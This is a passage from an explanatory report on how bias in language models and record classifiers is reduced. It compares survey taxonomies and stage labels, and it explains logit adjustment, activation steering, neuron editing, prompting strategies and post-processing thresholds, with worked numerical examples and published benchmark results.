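
For many methods, all three answers fall in the same row. For example, swapping gendered words in a training set is pre-processing, and replacing words in a finished assessment is post-processing. In hard cases, the answers fall in different rows. Gallegos and colleagues then often classify the method by what changes, so that answer helps readers find it in their survey. An organisation deciding whether it can use the method needs the answer about access.

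### Prompts and trained prefixes

A written prompt counts as pre-processing in the survey, but the deployer adds it while the model is in use and needs only an interface to the model. An employer that assumes pre-processing requires the training data would overlook prompting, one of the few methods open to it.

A trained prefix looks similar but requires much more access to the model. It is a series of vectors placed before the input in place of ordinary words. Training adjusts the prefix and leaves the model's own weights frozen. A firm still needs those weights, because it has to trace prediction errors back through the model to the prefix. GEEP, one method in the survey, trains a prefix on gender-neutral text. Gallegos and colleagues class trained prefixes as pre-processing too, because they are added to the input, but the timing of the method and the access it requires both suggest in-training.

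Control tokens require changes both during training and when the model is used. One team sorted training dialogues by whether they contained masculine words, feminine words, both or neither, and added a matching code to each prompt. The model learned what the codes meant, so a deployer could later request a reply without gendered words by adding the code for "neither". The codes don't have this effect on a model that wasn't trained with them.

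### Add-on modules

Gallegos and colleagues class modular debiasing networks as intra-processing, although the modules need training. They point out that many in-training methods change a model permanently, while users may still want the original for questions where gender matters. A module leaves the original intact. One project trained a separate set of small weight changes for each kind of bias, so a deployer can apply only the set it needs.

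A firm that runs the model doesn't have to do any training if a developer has published a module it can load. Otherwise, the firm has to build its own and needs everything that in-training requires.

The survey puts three very similar techniques in three different stages.

| Technique | What someone trains | Stage in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | vectors in front of the input | pre-processing |
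| Adapter layers | small layers between the model's own layers | in-training |
| Adapter module | a small network, and a part that combines it with the model | intra-processing |

All three methods freeze the original weights and train a small addition. A firm that can use one can probably use the others, so the different labels suggest a difference in access that hardly exists. The 2020 definition would have grouped them together, since it covered "augmenting" a model's weights as well as updating them.

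Acmite, the method by Lan and colleagues, spans two stages. Its trained adapter switches on only if a prompt's highest similarity to 3,953 stored descriptions of stereotypes is at least 0.60. Other prompts go to the original model. Training the adapter is in-training, while switching it on and off fits intra-processing. Evaluations of such a system should test both parts, because even a good adapter does nothing for a prompt that the switch misses.

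### Pruning after training

Pruning removes some of a model's weights by setting them to zero. Gallegos and colleagues class it as in-training, although they note that it can happen "either during or after the training". Movement pruning fits the in-training label. In the version they describe, a team froze a model's weights and trained a score for each one with a debiasing objective. The team then used a cut-off on the scores to choose which weights to remove.

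Another method in the survey, WANDA, needs no such training. It multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the activations the weight usually receives, and removes the weights with the smallest products. For example, it would remove a weight of 0.5 that receives activations of about 0.1 (a product of 0.05) before a weight of 0.2 that receives activations of about 2 (a product of 0.4). WANDA belongs in intra-processing because it starts from a finished model and involves no gradient updates. Marcinkevičs and colleagues also called their own pruning method intra-processing.

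Pruning can also make a model less fair. Gallegos and colleagues cite a study in which removing 10–20% of the weights with WANDA made models more resistant to attempts to bypass their safeguards, but removing many more did harm. In another study, removing 30% or more of the weights from hate-speech classifiers increased gender, racial and religious bias. A firm that prunes a model only to make it faster should therefore repeat its fairness tests.

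### Projection at several stages

Projection removes the part of an embedding that lies along a particular direction. If x is the embedding of a word and v is a direction of length 1 that separates masculine from feminine words, the new embedding is

x′ = x − (x · v)v

Real embeddings often have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), and let the embedding of "engineer" be x = (2, 1). Then x · v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the new embedding is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so "engineer" no longer leans towards either gender along that direction.

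Gallegos and colleagues discuss projection at three stages. In pre-processing, a developer projects the embeddings and starts fine-tuning from the results. In-training methods penalize the part of an embedding that lies along v, so the model learns to keep that part small. In intra-processing, a program applies the projection each time the model computes the next token. All three placements are consistent with the three questions, because projection changes different things at different times.

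Surveys also disagree about how to classify individual projection methods. Iterative nullspace projection trains a simple classifier to predict gender from the embeddings, removes the directions the classifier relies on, and repeats. Gallegos and colleagues class it as pre-processing, and Chu and colleagues as in-training. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in Large Language Models*, call it "post-model". Trhlik and colleagues follow them, saying such methods "leave the model intact and adjust only representations". Developers can use the method at any of these points, so they have to check where each paper applied it. Trhlik and colleagues also warn that more complex classifiers often still find traces of the attribute afterwards.

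### Later classifications

Chu and colleagues adopt the four stages and define intra-processing as reducing bias "during the inference stage without requiring additional training". They include model editing, which changes selected weights of a trained model, so part of their category is close to the 2020 sense of the term. They class most prompts as pre-processing but put chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, in post-processing. Such a prompt changes the input and takes effect before the answer is complete, and neither fact supports calling it post-processing. It does work on closed models, as rewriting does.

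The survey *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) also sorts papers into the four stages and puts chain-of-thought in post-processing. Some software also uses the scheme. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) presents a Python package for language models that offers pre-, in- and intra-processing methods.

Guo and colleagues use three stages. Pre-model methods work by "preprocessing the input data prior to training LLMs". Intra-model methods work by "changing the model's architecture and/or picking the best model", and include changes to the training objective. Post-model methods work by "calibrating the outputs at the decision-making stage", and include prompts, projection and changes to token probabilities. "Intra-model" corresponds to what Gallegos and colleagues call in-training, and "post-model" includes most of what they call intra-processing.

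*Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps four stages but replaces intra-processing with "inference-time" methods, "applied when the trained model is generating a response". Including prompts in this category makes the timing consistent, but the category mixes methods that need access to token probabilities with methods that work through any interface.

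Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) return to pre-, in- and post-processing in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They define post-processing as "modifying model outputs or decision behavior at inference time", so it includes changes to how a model chooses tokens. They define in-processing as "modifying model parameters or optimization objectives during training or adaptation", which includes fine-tuning.

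Arzaghi and colleagues' own method shows how little the 2020 category of intra-processing is now recognized. The method starts by prompting a trained model with questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" Suppose the model gives "women" a probability of 0.06 and "men" 0.02. As shares of their combined probability, these are 75% and 25%, a gap of 50 percentage points. Fine-tuning narrows such gaps, while a penalty keeps the model close to the original on neutral prompts. The method takes a trained model and a dataset and returns a fairer model, as Savani and colleagues required of intra-processing, but Arzaghi and colleagues call it a model-level method.

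The table compares where these schemes put three common kinds of intervention.

| Work | Changing the training objective | Changing token probabilities | Writing a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | in-training | intra-processing | pre-processing |
| Chu and colleagues | in-training | intra-processing | pre-processing, or post-processing for chain-of-thought |
| Guo and colleagues | intra-model | post-model | post-model |
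| Chen and colleagues | in-training | inference-time | inference-time |
| Arzaghi and colleagues | in-processing | post-processing | post-processing |

Other authors use broader groups. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* sorts methods into only two groups, those based on the training process and those based on post-processing. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) uses "post-hoc" for four methods that change logits, activations, weights and prompts. All four start from a trained model, but a customer of a closed model could normally change only the prompts.

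Methods that share a name can require different access to a model. "Self-debiasing" originally referred to a technique that compares a model's next-word probabilities with and without a description of the bias, then favours the less biased words. This requires access to the probabilities. A later technique with the same name needs only a second request asking the model to reconsider its first answer. Chen and colleagues cite both under inference-time methods.

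### Stage, access or mechanism

The best argument for a separate fourth stage is that changing token probabilities and rewriting finished text require different access to the model. A firm that runs an open-weight model can do both, while an employer using a closed model can usually only rewrite finished text. If a paper calls both post-processing, the employer has to read the details to learn which methods it can use.

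But intra-processing itself includes methods that require different kinds of access. Blocking listed words requires control over the next token, while building a debiasing module requires a training run. Gallegos and colleagues say their taxonomies follow "the types of interventions to which a researcher or practitioner has access", but their stages are only a rough guide to that access.

Sorting by access would put written prompts, chain-of-thought and rewriting together, since they all work through an ordinary interface. Methods that alter logits or activations would form another group, followed by those that update weights and those that change the original training data. The employer could then see its options at once. But access depends on the provider as well as the method, and it can change with a new release, as it did with OpenAI's log-probabilities, so the list would need regular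 updates.

Sorting by mechanism is more stable. Lan and colleagues divide methods into those that act on data and training, those that act on representations and parameters, and those that act on inference. This helps predict side effects, since a change to the weights can affect every later prompt. However, their middle group includes both BiasEdit, which rewrites weights, and DSO, which steers activations. A deployer can switch steering off for a single request but must restore the old weights to undo an edit.

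The four stages are still useful as search terms because so many papers use them, but the answers to the three questions are more informative when making a decision about a particular system. If a vendor tells an employer that it has "applied intra-processing", the employer should ask whether the vendor changed the weights, whether the correction runs on every request, and who has to repeat the work when a new model version comes out.

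## Changing a language model's behaviour at inference

A firm that runs an open-weight model can change the model's logits or activations during generation, while an employer that uses a closed model can usually work only with the prompts and the model's answers.

### Changing the logits

The simplest method is to block words. Before the model picks a token, a program sets the logits of all listed words to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. This works for slurs, which are never needed to assess a job applicant, but it works badly for ordinary words.

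Suppose a model has written "The nurse finished the shift and then" and the next word can only be "she", "he" or "they", with logits of 2.0, 0 and 0.5. Raising e to each logit gives 7.39, 1 and 1.65, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 74%, 10% and 16%. Blocking "she" raises "they" to 62% and "he" to 38%, even if the text has already introduced the nurse as Maria.

A less drastic method uses two extra models to adjust the logits. Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, describes one from 2021, DExperts, which contrasts a non-toxic "expert" with a toxic "anti-expert". To reduce gender bias, a firm could fine-tune the anti-expert on stereotyped text and the expert on balanced text. The program then computes

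new logit = original logit + α × (expert's logit − anti-expert's logit)

If the two extra models rate a word equally, its logit stays the same. If the anti-expert rates it higher, its logit falls. With more invented numbers, the nurse example looks like this:

| | "she" | "he" | "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Expert's logit | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Anti-expert's logit | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
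| Expert minus anti-expert | −1.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Probability with α = 0 | 74% | 10% | 16% |
| Probability with α = 0.5 | 54% | 20% | 26% |
| Probability with α = 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Probability with α = 2 | 8% | 57% | 35% |

With α = 2 the correction overshoots, and the model now gives "he" the higher probability. The firm has to find one value of α that works acceptably across all its sentences. It also has to run three models for every token. The two extra models can be smaller than the main one, but they need the same vocabulary, because the program subtracts their logits token by token.

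Schick, Udupa and Schütze's original form of self-debiasing, from 2021, avoids the extra models. It runs one model with and without a statement that the text contains discrimination. If the statement makes a word more likely, the program multiplies the word's original probability by e^(λΔ), where Δ is the probability without the statement minus the probability with it. Suppose the statement raises the probability of "she" from 74% to 84%. Then Δ = −0.10, and with λ = 10 the factor is e^−1, or 0.37. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, "she" has 51%, "they" 30% and "he" 19%. The method can correct only biases that the model associates with the statement, so if the statement doesn't make "she" more likely, the method doesn't reduce that word's probability.

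Researchers still use both ideas. *Self-Debias* (2026) compares its training method with a 2024 technique that contrasts a biased context with a neutral one. *COFT* (2026), a decoding method that leaves the model's weights unchanged, includes DExperts-style steering among its comparisons. COFT sets aside 10–15% of each dataset to calibrate its thresholds, so a firm needs suitable examples before it can use the method.

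### Steering the activations

Changing the activations requires more access, because the program has to read and overwrite values inside the network while it runs. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) shows the basic procedure on GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019:

1. Run the model on sentences that people have labelled biased or neutral, and record the activations at every layer.
2. At each layer, train a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. High accuracy means that the layer represents the difference clearly.
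3. At a layer where the classifier does well, subtract the average activation for biased sentences from the average for neutral ones. The result is the steering vector v.
4. While the model writes, replace each activation h at that layer with h + αv.

If the neutral average is (1, 3) and the biased average is (3, 2), then v = (−2, 1). With α = 0.5, an activation of (4, 1) becomes (3, 1.5).

*BiasGym* (2025) uses a similar procedure but first fine-tunes a special token to carry the bias, so researchers can trigger it reliably. It then computes the vector from stereotyped paragraphs and unbiased versions of them that another language model wrote.

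Steering doesn't have the same effect on every input. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which a steering vector that worked on some inputs had no effect, or the opposite effect, on others. A firm therefore can't rely on an average improvement and should check how many individual answers got worse.

### When a lower bias score means fewer answers

Steering can also appear to reduce bias when the model has only stopped answering, as may have happened with preference tuning. *Beyond Bias Scores* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on BBQ, where "can't be determined" is the right answer to ambiguous questions. One describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book a cab on Uber and asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The answerable version adds that the grandson was struggling with the app.

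Li and colleagues show that BBQ's bias score for ambiguous questions is a product:

bias score = share of questions the model answers × (2 × share of those answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

Suppose a model names a person in 90% of cases and 60% of those answers fit the stereotype. Its score is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If steering makes it name a person in only 45% of cases, the score falls to 0.09, even though 60% of the answers that name a person still fit the stereotype.

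This caution is appropriate for ambiguous questions, but it also affects answerable ones. Li and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, on 28,824 BBQ questions in 11 categories. The bias score for ambiguous questions fell in all 11 categories. The score for answerable questions, which ignores "unknown" answers, fell in only eight and rose for age and religion. In a test of 1,500 answerable questions, steering changed 20.8% of the answers to "unknown", which is always incorrect for these questions.

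The results also depended on how the researchers applied the vector. The table shows what happened on the age questions.

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Stereotyped share of all responses | Stereotyped share when the model names a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9% | 51.5% |
| Remove the bias direction from the activations | 43.0% | 55.2% |
| Add a steering vector | 48.3% | 48.9% |
| One-line instruction | 39.6% | 46.1% |

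Removing the direction improved the results in the first column, but the remaining answers became more stereotyped (second column). Adding a vector had a smaller but real effect. The one-line instruction, which needs no access to the activations, worked best.

On Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, steering barely changed how often the model answered, and the score for answerable questions fell in all six categories tested. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the answer rate next to every bias score. They also used gradients to build a steering direction that leaves the logit of the "unknown" option roughly unchanged. On Qwen2.5-7B, this direction distorted the answer rate 14 times less than the ordinary one. Other gradient-based directions worked about as well without that constraint, so the improvement probably comes from using gradients.

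### Editing individual neurons

Steering shifts a whole layer, but a more selective edit changes only the neurons (single units of the network) that contribute most to the bias. *Bi-Directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in the layer just before the logits.

First, they look for words that trigger stereotypes in the model. They insert candidate words into sentences such as "The gender of this sensitive person is" and record the probability of each group. They then calculate the entropy of these probabilities, which is high when the groups are about equally likely and low when one group is much more likely. With two groups, an even split has an entropy of 1 bit and a 90–10 split has 0.47. The words with the lowest entropy are the strongest triggers. For gender in Llama 3.1, the top five adjectives were "gentle", "nurturing", "sensitive", "soft" and "sweet".

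Next, they measure each neuron's contribution by raising its value from zero to its normal level in 20 steps and adding up the effect on the bias. The forward version measures how confidently the model predicts a person's group when given a trigger word. The backward version names the group and measures how much the model's descriptions of people differ between groups.

Finally, they rank the neurons and fix the top 10–40% at a constant value, such as −1 or 1, whenever the model runs. They choose the share and the constant by trying 20 combinations.

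The table compares the two versions with two kinds of prompt on Llama 3.1 8B. The BBQ columns show accuracy, averaged over gender, nationality and religion. The last column shows how much more often the model chose the stereotyped option than the other one on WinoBias, a test in which it fills in a missing word such as "he" or "she" in a sentence about two workers.

| Method | BBQ, ambiguous | BBQ, answerable | WinoBias gap |
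|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 54.5% | 91.2% | 25.3 points |
| Instruction to be fair | 75.1% | 86.1% | 16.2 points |
| Asking first which options rest on invalid assumptions | 87.7% | 73.0% | 71.2 points |
| Neuron editing, forward | 66.5% | 88.9% | 5.1 points |
| Neuron editing, backward | 74.5% | 89.0% | 1.0 point |

Backward editing matched the simple instruction on ambiguous questions and lost less accuracy on answerable ones. When Lin and colleagues edited randomly chosen neurons instead of those the forward method had selected, the WinoBias gap stayed at about 26 points. Backward editing worked less well on Mistral 7B, where it reduced the gap only from 22.5 points to 12.4.

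In a test closer to hiring, Llama 3.1 had to identify people's occupations from their biographies. Backward editing reduced the difference in true positive rates between men and women from 6.1 percentage points to 1.4. But accuracy for women fell from 76.4% to 70.6%, while accuracy for men rose from 69.2% to 71.6%, so much of the gap closed because the model got worse at recognising women's occupations. On the smaller Llama 3.2, accuracy rose for both groups.

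Stronger edits damage the model's language ability. In one setting, fixing 40% of the neurons at −2 cut Llama 3.1's preference for gender stereotypes from 77% to 46%, where 50% is neutral. The model then preferred a meaningful sentence to a nonsensical one in 71% of cases, down from 100%. Lin and colleagues prove that a larger change in the output allows a larger change in bias, and point out that a model producing random text would show almost no bias. A firm should therefore set a minimum for language ability before it searches for the fairest setting.

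### Replacing the signal along connections

In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) intervene on the connections between a network's components, which they call edges. They start with a biased prompt such as "Afghan people are so", which a model may complete with "poor". They then replace the nationality without changing the prompt's length. One replacement is "Emirati", chosen because they had observed no bias in the models' completions of "Emirati people are so".

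Each edge's score estimates how much the bias would change if that edge carried its value from the second prompt while all the others kept their values from the first. A gradient-based approximation scores all the edges at once, without a separate run for each. Correcting the model involves running both prompts and replacing the values on the highest-scoring edges, 400 in GPT-2 Small and 3,000 in Llama 2.

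On the Afghan sentence pattern, this reduced GPT-2 Small's bias by 36%. It also reduced the model's scores for judging grammar by 23% and for recognising names of people, places and organisations by 20%, because the same edges serve several purposes. Llama 2's bias fell by 9–35%, depending on the sentence pattern, and its scores on the two language tasks fell by at most 7%. GPT-2 Large's bias rose by 9% on "Afghan people are so" but fell by 71% on "As expected, Afghan people are so".

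The important edges for nationality bias differed between those two patterns, even though the sentences mean almost the same thing. The edges also changed after fine-tuning, even on Shakespeare, so a firm would have to repeat the search each time it fine-tuned its model. It would also have to create a substitute prompt for every request, which means detecting the word to replace and running the model twice. This makes the method more useful for studying bias than for correcting a product.

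### Attention and detachable modules

Attention determines how much each word in the context influences the next one. The model gives every earlier word a score and turns the scores into shares, just as it turns logits into probabilities. If a group's name has a score of 2 and the only other word has a score of 0, their shares are 88% and 12%. Halving all the scores changes the shares to 73% and 27%, so the group's name has less influence. The firm can try several scaling factors on validation data and keep the best. But the same factor applies to every word, including those that ought to have the most influence.

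The firm can attach and detach debiasing modules. If it uses several at once, it needs to test the combination separately, because each module changes the activations that the next one receives.

### Instructions and examples

The employer cannot use any of these methods on a closed model, but it can write a better prompt. The main risk is that the model becomes too reluctant to answer, as Li and colleagues found with steering.

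In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) used BBQ to test an instruction to use only the given context and watch for bias. On ambiguous questions, it reduced the error rate of Qwen3-14B from 1.30% to 0.16%. On answerable questions, it raised the error rate from 11.06% to 29.15%, mostly because the model chose "unknown" when the text gave the answer. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was much less sensitive to the wording, with error rates of 10–12% on answerable questions under either prompt.

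If an employer tells a model to avoid assumptions, the model might likewise report that it can't tell whether an applicant has the required licence, even though the CV lists it. Adding worked examples to the prompt may help, as long as some have an answer in the text and others don't. If none do, the examples teach the model to say "unknown".

Another option is to ask the model to reconsider its first answer. *Self-Debias* describes three versions. The first asks the model whether it is sure. The second tells it that its answer contained bias or errors, even when it didn't, which can make the model change a correct answer. The third asks it to criticise its answer against set criteria, such as fairness, and then rewrite it.

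### Several personas

Chen and colleagues have one model answer a question as several personas. For a question about a grandfather and a grandson, the model answers once as each of them and once as a neutral member of the public. In each of three further rounds, the model revises each persona's answer using all the previous answers. It then combines the results into a final answer without adopting a persona.

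| Method, on Llama 3.1 8B | BBQ, ambiguous | BBQ, answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 60.1% | 90.0% |
| One prompt asking for both groups' perspectives | 53.6% | 86.0% |
| Asking the model to reconsider and avoid bias | 83.2% | 81.0% |
| Debate without personas | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Three personas | 90.5% | 87.6% |

Asking the model only to consider both perspectives made it less accurate than it was with the ordinary prompt. Removing the neutral persona lowered average accuracy from 89% to 78% and raised the bias score by a third. Most of the benefit came from the first round of revision, so an employer could save money by stopping there.

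The method also works through an ordinary interface. On a sample of 880 BBQ questions, it reduced the bias score of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old closed model, from 0.058 to 0.014 with almost no change in accuracy. But the researchers took the personas from BBQ's labels, which state the two groups in each question. An employer would have to decide which groups matter for each applicant, and many applicants belong to several.

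### Choosing among candidates

An employer can also request several answers and pick one. The simplest rule is a majority vote, but voting doesn't remove a bias that most of the answers share. When Chen and colleagues applied majority voting to Llama 3.1 8B with an ordinary prompt, accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 60% to 63%, but the bias score also rose, from 0.078 to 0.088.

Ramineni and colleagues therefore filter the answers before the vote. They had studied reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, and found that overthinking was the best sign of a biased result, ahead of openly stereotyped reasoning. They define overthinking as excessive doubt, such as returning to the same options more than three times. When it occurred together with an unsupported assumption or outside claims about a group, up to 30% of answers were biased, over 40 times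 the usual rate.

For each question, the method generates eight traces with answers. A second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, flags the traces likely to lead to bias, and the method takes a majority vote over the remaining answers. The table gives accuracy on BBQ, followed by the share of answers that were both wrong and stereotyped.

| Model | One answer | Vote among all eight | Vote after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
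| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.5% / 3.6% | 90.0% / 2.6% | 90.7% / 1.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.5% / 4.3% | 90.0% / 4.0% | 91.2% / 2.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.6% / 16.8% | 69.1% / 16.5% | 75.1% / 11.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.3% / 13.4% | 72.6% / 12.4% | 77.3% / 7.4% |

The filter reduced bias in all four models without lowering accuracy, which few of the prompts did. However, it needs access to the model's reasoning, which many closed models don't show or show only in summary. The judge is also unreliable. On GPT-OSS-120B, the correlation between its verdicts and biased answers was only 0.08 to 0.41, depending on the prompt and the amount of reasoning.

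### Judging each word

Raheem's method corrects a model while it writes but needs neither weights nor logits. It uses a process reward model, which scores each step of a task instead of only the result. Here each step is a word, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, rates it from 0 to 1 for fairness and for fluency. Raheem tested three ways of using the judge:

- Best-of-N requests several candidate words and keeps the one with the best combined score.
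- Sequential revision has the judge explain what is wrong with a word that scores below 0.8 for fairness. The model then proposes another, up to five times.
- Constitutional self-audit has the model check its own word against eight written principles. The judge only compares the revisions.

The test used 100 English and 100 Urdu sentences, each with one missing word. These are the average fairness scores for English:

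| Model | No correction | Best-of-N | Sequential revision | Self-audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

Best-of-N failed on the three small models because their candidates were nearly identical. Sequential revision also scored highest in Urdu, at 0.84 to 0.92.

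The method's lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same judge guides the revisions and grades the results, and no people checked the ratings. In a sentence about a new lead surgeon, the uncorrected model followed "all the nurses immediately looked to" with "him", and the judge gave the full continuation 0.30 for fairness. Continuations with "her" and "them" both got 1.00. A model that made every surgeon a woman could therefore get a perfect score on such sentences while having a new bias. The method helped least with social class and disability, possibly because the judge detects those stereotypes less well.

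In a second test, the models continued ten English prompts for 20 words each, with a correction at every word. GPT-4o-mini's fairness score rose from 0.46 to about 0.65 with sequential revision or self-audit. The small models often wrote incoherent sentences, and Llama's fluency fell as low as 0.14 with Best-of-N. Raheem suggests judging whole sentences instead, so that a weak model could finish each one first.

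### Lost dialects and lost facts

A biased detector does more damage during generation than afterwards, because it can intervene at every word. Suppose it wrongly rejects 0.2% of harmless words in standard English and 2% in African American English. A harmless 100-word passage then has an 82% chance of passing unchanged in standard English (0.998^100), but only a 13% chance in African American English (0.98^100). An anti-expert can cause similar harm if its training text includes harmless dialect that a detector labelled toxic, because subtracting its logits then makes the dialect less likely throughout generation.

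Corrections can also remove true information about groups. A model needs such information to answer health questions, because some diseases are more common in one sex or ethnic group. Tests in which the ideal answer is always neutral can't detect this loss. The firm should add questions where the group matters and count a neutral answer to them as an error.

### Added delay

Methods that work through text alone need the least access but can be the slowest. The table shows the number of requests needed for one answer, or for a 200-word text in the last row, and how many of those requests must wait for an earlier one to finish.

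| Method | Requests | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction | 1 | 1 |
| Asking the model to reconsider | 2 | 2 |
| Filtering eight reasoning traces | 16 | 2 |
| Three personas, three rounds of revision | 13 | 5 |
| Sequential revision of every word | about 450 | about 450 |

The last row uses Raheem's measurements for GPT-4o-mini, an average of 1.08 requests to the model and 1.15 to the judge per word. If each request took half a second, a 200-word assessment would take almost four minutes.

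Raheem tried to save time by first asking the model whether a word could reinforce a stereotype, and starting the correction only if it answered "yes". Gemma 3 answered "yes" for 95.5% of words, so this gate saved almost no time there. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" for only 13%. With that model, the gate lowered the total for Best-of-N from 4.65 to 2.58 requests per word, but raised it for sequential revision from 2.23 to 2.72, because most words had needed no revision anyway.

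An employer that processes applications overnight has time for 16 requests per applicant, especially if most of them run at the same time. A firm whose chatbot has to reply within a second or two is largely limited to instructions and, if it runs the model itself, changes to the logits or activations.

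## Choosing among the open stages: what comparisons found

An organisation that can intervene at several stages has stronger evidence to guide its choice for models that classify records, such as the bank's, than for language models. In both cases, a stage can appear to work best because of how the researchers set up the comparison.

### An early comparison on the Adult dataset

In 2013 Kamiran and colleagues compared their own methods by training decision trees on the Adult dataset.

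| Method | Selection-rate gap between men and women | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 16.65 points | 86.01% |
| Training on cleaned data | 3.32 points | 84.44% |
| Relabelling the leaves of a trained tree | 0 | above 80% |

Cleaning the data narrowed the gap by 13.33 points and lowered accuracy by 1.57 points. Kamiran and colleagues call the accuracy of leaf relabelling reasonably high but give no exact figure.

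A bank can't tell from these results which method is better, because the two methods end at different gaps. Leaf relabelling can stop early, so comparing it directly with cleaning would require its accuracy at a gap of about 3 points.

### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt designed their 2023 study to avoid comparing methods that leave different amounts of difference between groups, which they call different levels of slack. Most pre- and in-processing methods leave some difference, whereas researchers usually apply post-processing so that it removes the difference completely. Removing it completely lowers accuracy more, which puts post-processing at a disadvantage.

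A second problem is that the methods often use different underlying models, so a fairness method may perform better only because its model is better.

Cruz and Hardt solve the second problem with a step they call unprocessing. They take a model trained with a fairness method and give each group the cut-off that makes decisions most accurate, ignoring fairness. This is roughly the reverse of post-processing and shows how accurate the model's scores can be without the fairness constraint.

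Suppose a bank compares an ordinary model A with a model B from an in-processing method. The figures are invented.

| Model | Accuracy | Largest difference in error rates |
|---|---|---|
| A, as trained | 82.0% | 20 points |
| A, with cut-offs for exact equality | 78.5% | 0 |
| B, as trained | 80.0% | 5 points |
| B, unprocessed | 81.0% | 16 points |
| A, with cut-offs for a 5-point limit | 80.5% | 5 points |

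The second and third rows don't compare A and B at the same limit, because B has 5 points of slack and the adjusted version of A has none. A bank that saw only those rows would choose B. But unprocessing shows that B's scores are less accurate than A's (81% against 82%), so A is likely to do better at the same limit, as the last row confirms.

### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt used five American census datasets, with 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each, to predict people's income, employment, commuting time, health insurance and changes of address. They aimed to equalise error rates across four racial groups. On each dataset they trained 1,000 models, using 50 random settings for each of four ordinary learning algorithms and 16 combinations of these with pre- or in-processing methods. Further tests with two groups, and on a health survey, brought the total to 11,000 models.

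For each dataset, they selected the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, without considering its fairness. They then adjusted its cut-offs to meet a series of fairness limits, 1 percentage point apart. On new data, this model matched or beat all 1,000 models at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. The result was the same on all five datasets and in the further tests.

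They also compared the other methods with each other, using models built by gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. The two pre-processing methods gave poor trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. One, Zemel and colleagues' 2013 fair representation method, kept differences between groups small but lost a lot of accuracy. Two in-processing methods did best: the main method of Agarwal and colleagues, and FairGBM, a version of gradient boosting with fairness constraints. The Agarwal method took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

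The most accurate model sometimes used a fairness method. On two datasets it used a pre-processing method that removes correlations with race, and on a third it used the grid search by Agarwal and colleagues. Cruz and Hardt suggest that fairness methods may sometimes gain accuracy because they use more computation. A bank that can intervene at every stage should therefore include fairness methods among its candidates, pick the model with the most accurate scores, and set the cut-offs last. An earlier fairness step is then useful only to the extent that it makes the scores more accurate.

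A 2016 theorem by Hardt and colleagues helps explain the result. If a model's scores are close to the best possible estimates of each person's probability of the outcome, post-processing them is close to the best possible way to equalise error rates. Gradient boosting probably produces such scores on large tables of census data.

### Where the result may not hold

The study covers only tabular data and one fairness measure, equalized odds. Its smallest dataset had 49,000 rows, so it is a poor guide for a hospital with a few hundred cases.

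The winning method also needs to know every new person's race. American law generally forbids employers and lenders to set cut-offs by race, so for them the result is mostly a measure of how much accuracy they lose by complying. The ranking of the other methods is more useful to them because it suggests trying in-processing before pre-processing. But the census data include race, so they should check that ranking on models that do not receive race as an input.

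There are also theoretical exceptions: Cruz and Hardt cite 2017 work by Woodworth and colleagues, who found that post-processing is not optimal for some loss functions and types of model. To see how post-processing can fail, suppose that half of a bank's applicants would repay a loan. Predicting that men will repay and women will default would be right in 90% of cases. A credit test is right in 80% of cases, equally often for men and women.

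When sex and the test disagree, sex is more often right. The most accurate decisions therefore accept every man and reject every woman. They are 90% accurate but violate equalized odds completely. If the bank has only these decisions, which contain no information except sex, it can equalize the error rates only by accepting everyone with the same probability, which gives 50% accuracy. A model that used only the test would be 80% accurate and satisfy equalized odds exactly.

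The bank avoids this trap if it has the scores.

| Applicant | Probability of repaying |
|---|---|
| Man who passes the test | 97% |
| Man who fails the test | 69% |
| Woman who passes the test | 31% |
| Woman who fails the test | 3% |

With a cut-off of 80% for men and 20% for women, it accepts exactly the people who pass. Post-processing fails here only when the model's output leaves out the useful information. This is another reason for a hospital to ask its vendor for scores instead of flags. Cruz and Hardt found no sign of such failures in their data.

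### Rechecking the 2020 comparison

The same two checks weaken the result from Savani and colleagues that favoured intra-processing over post-processing.

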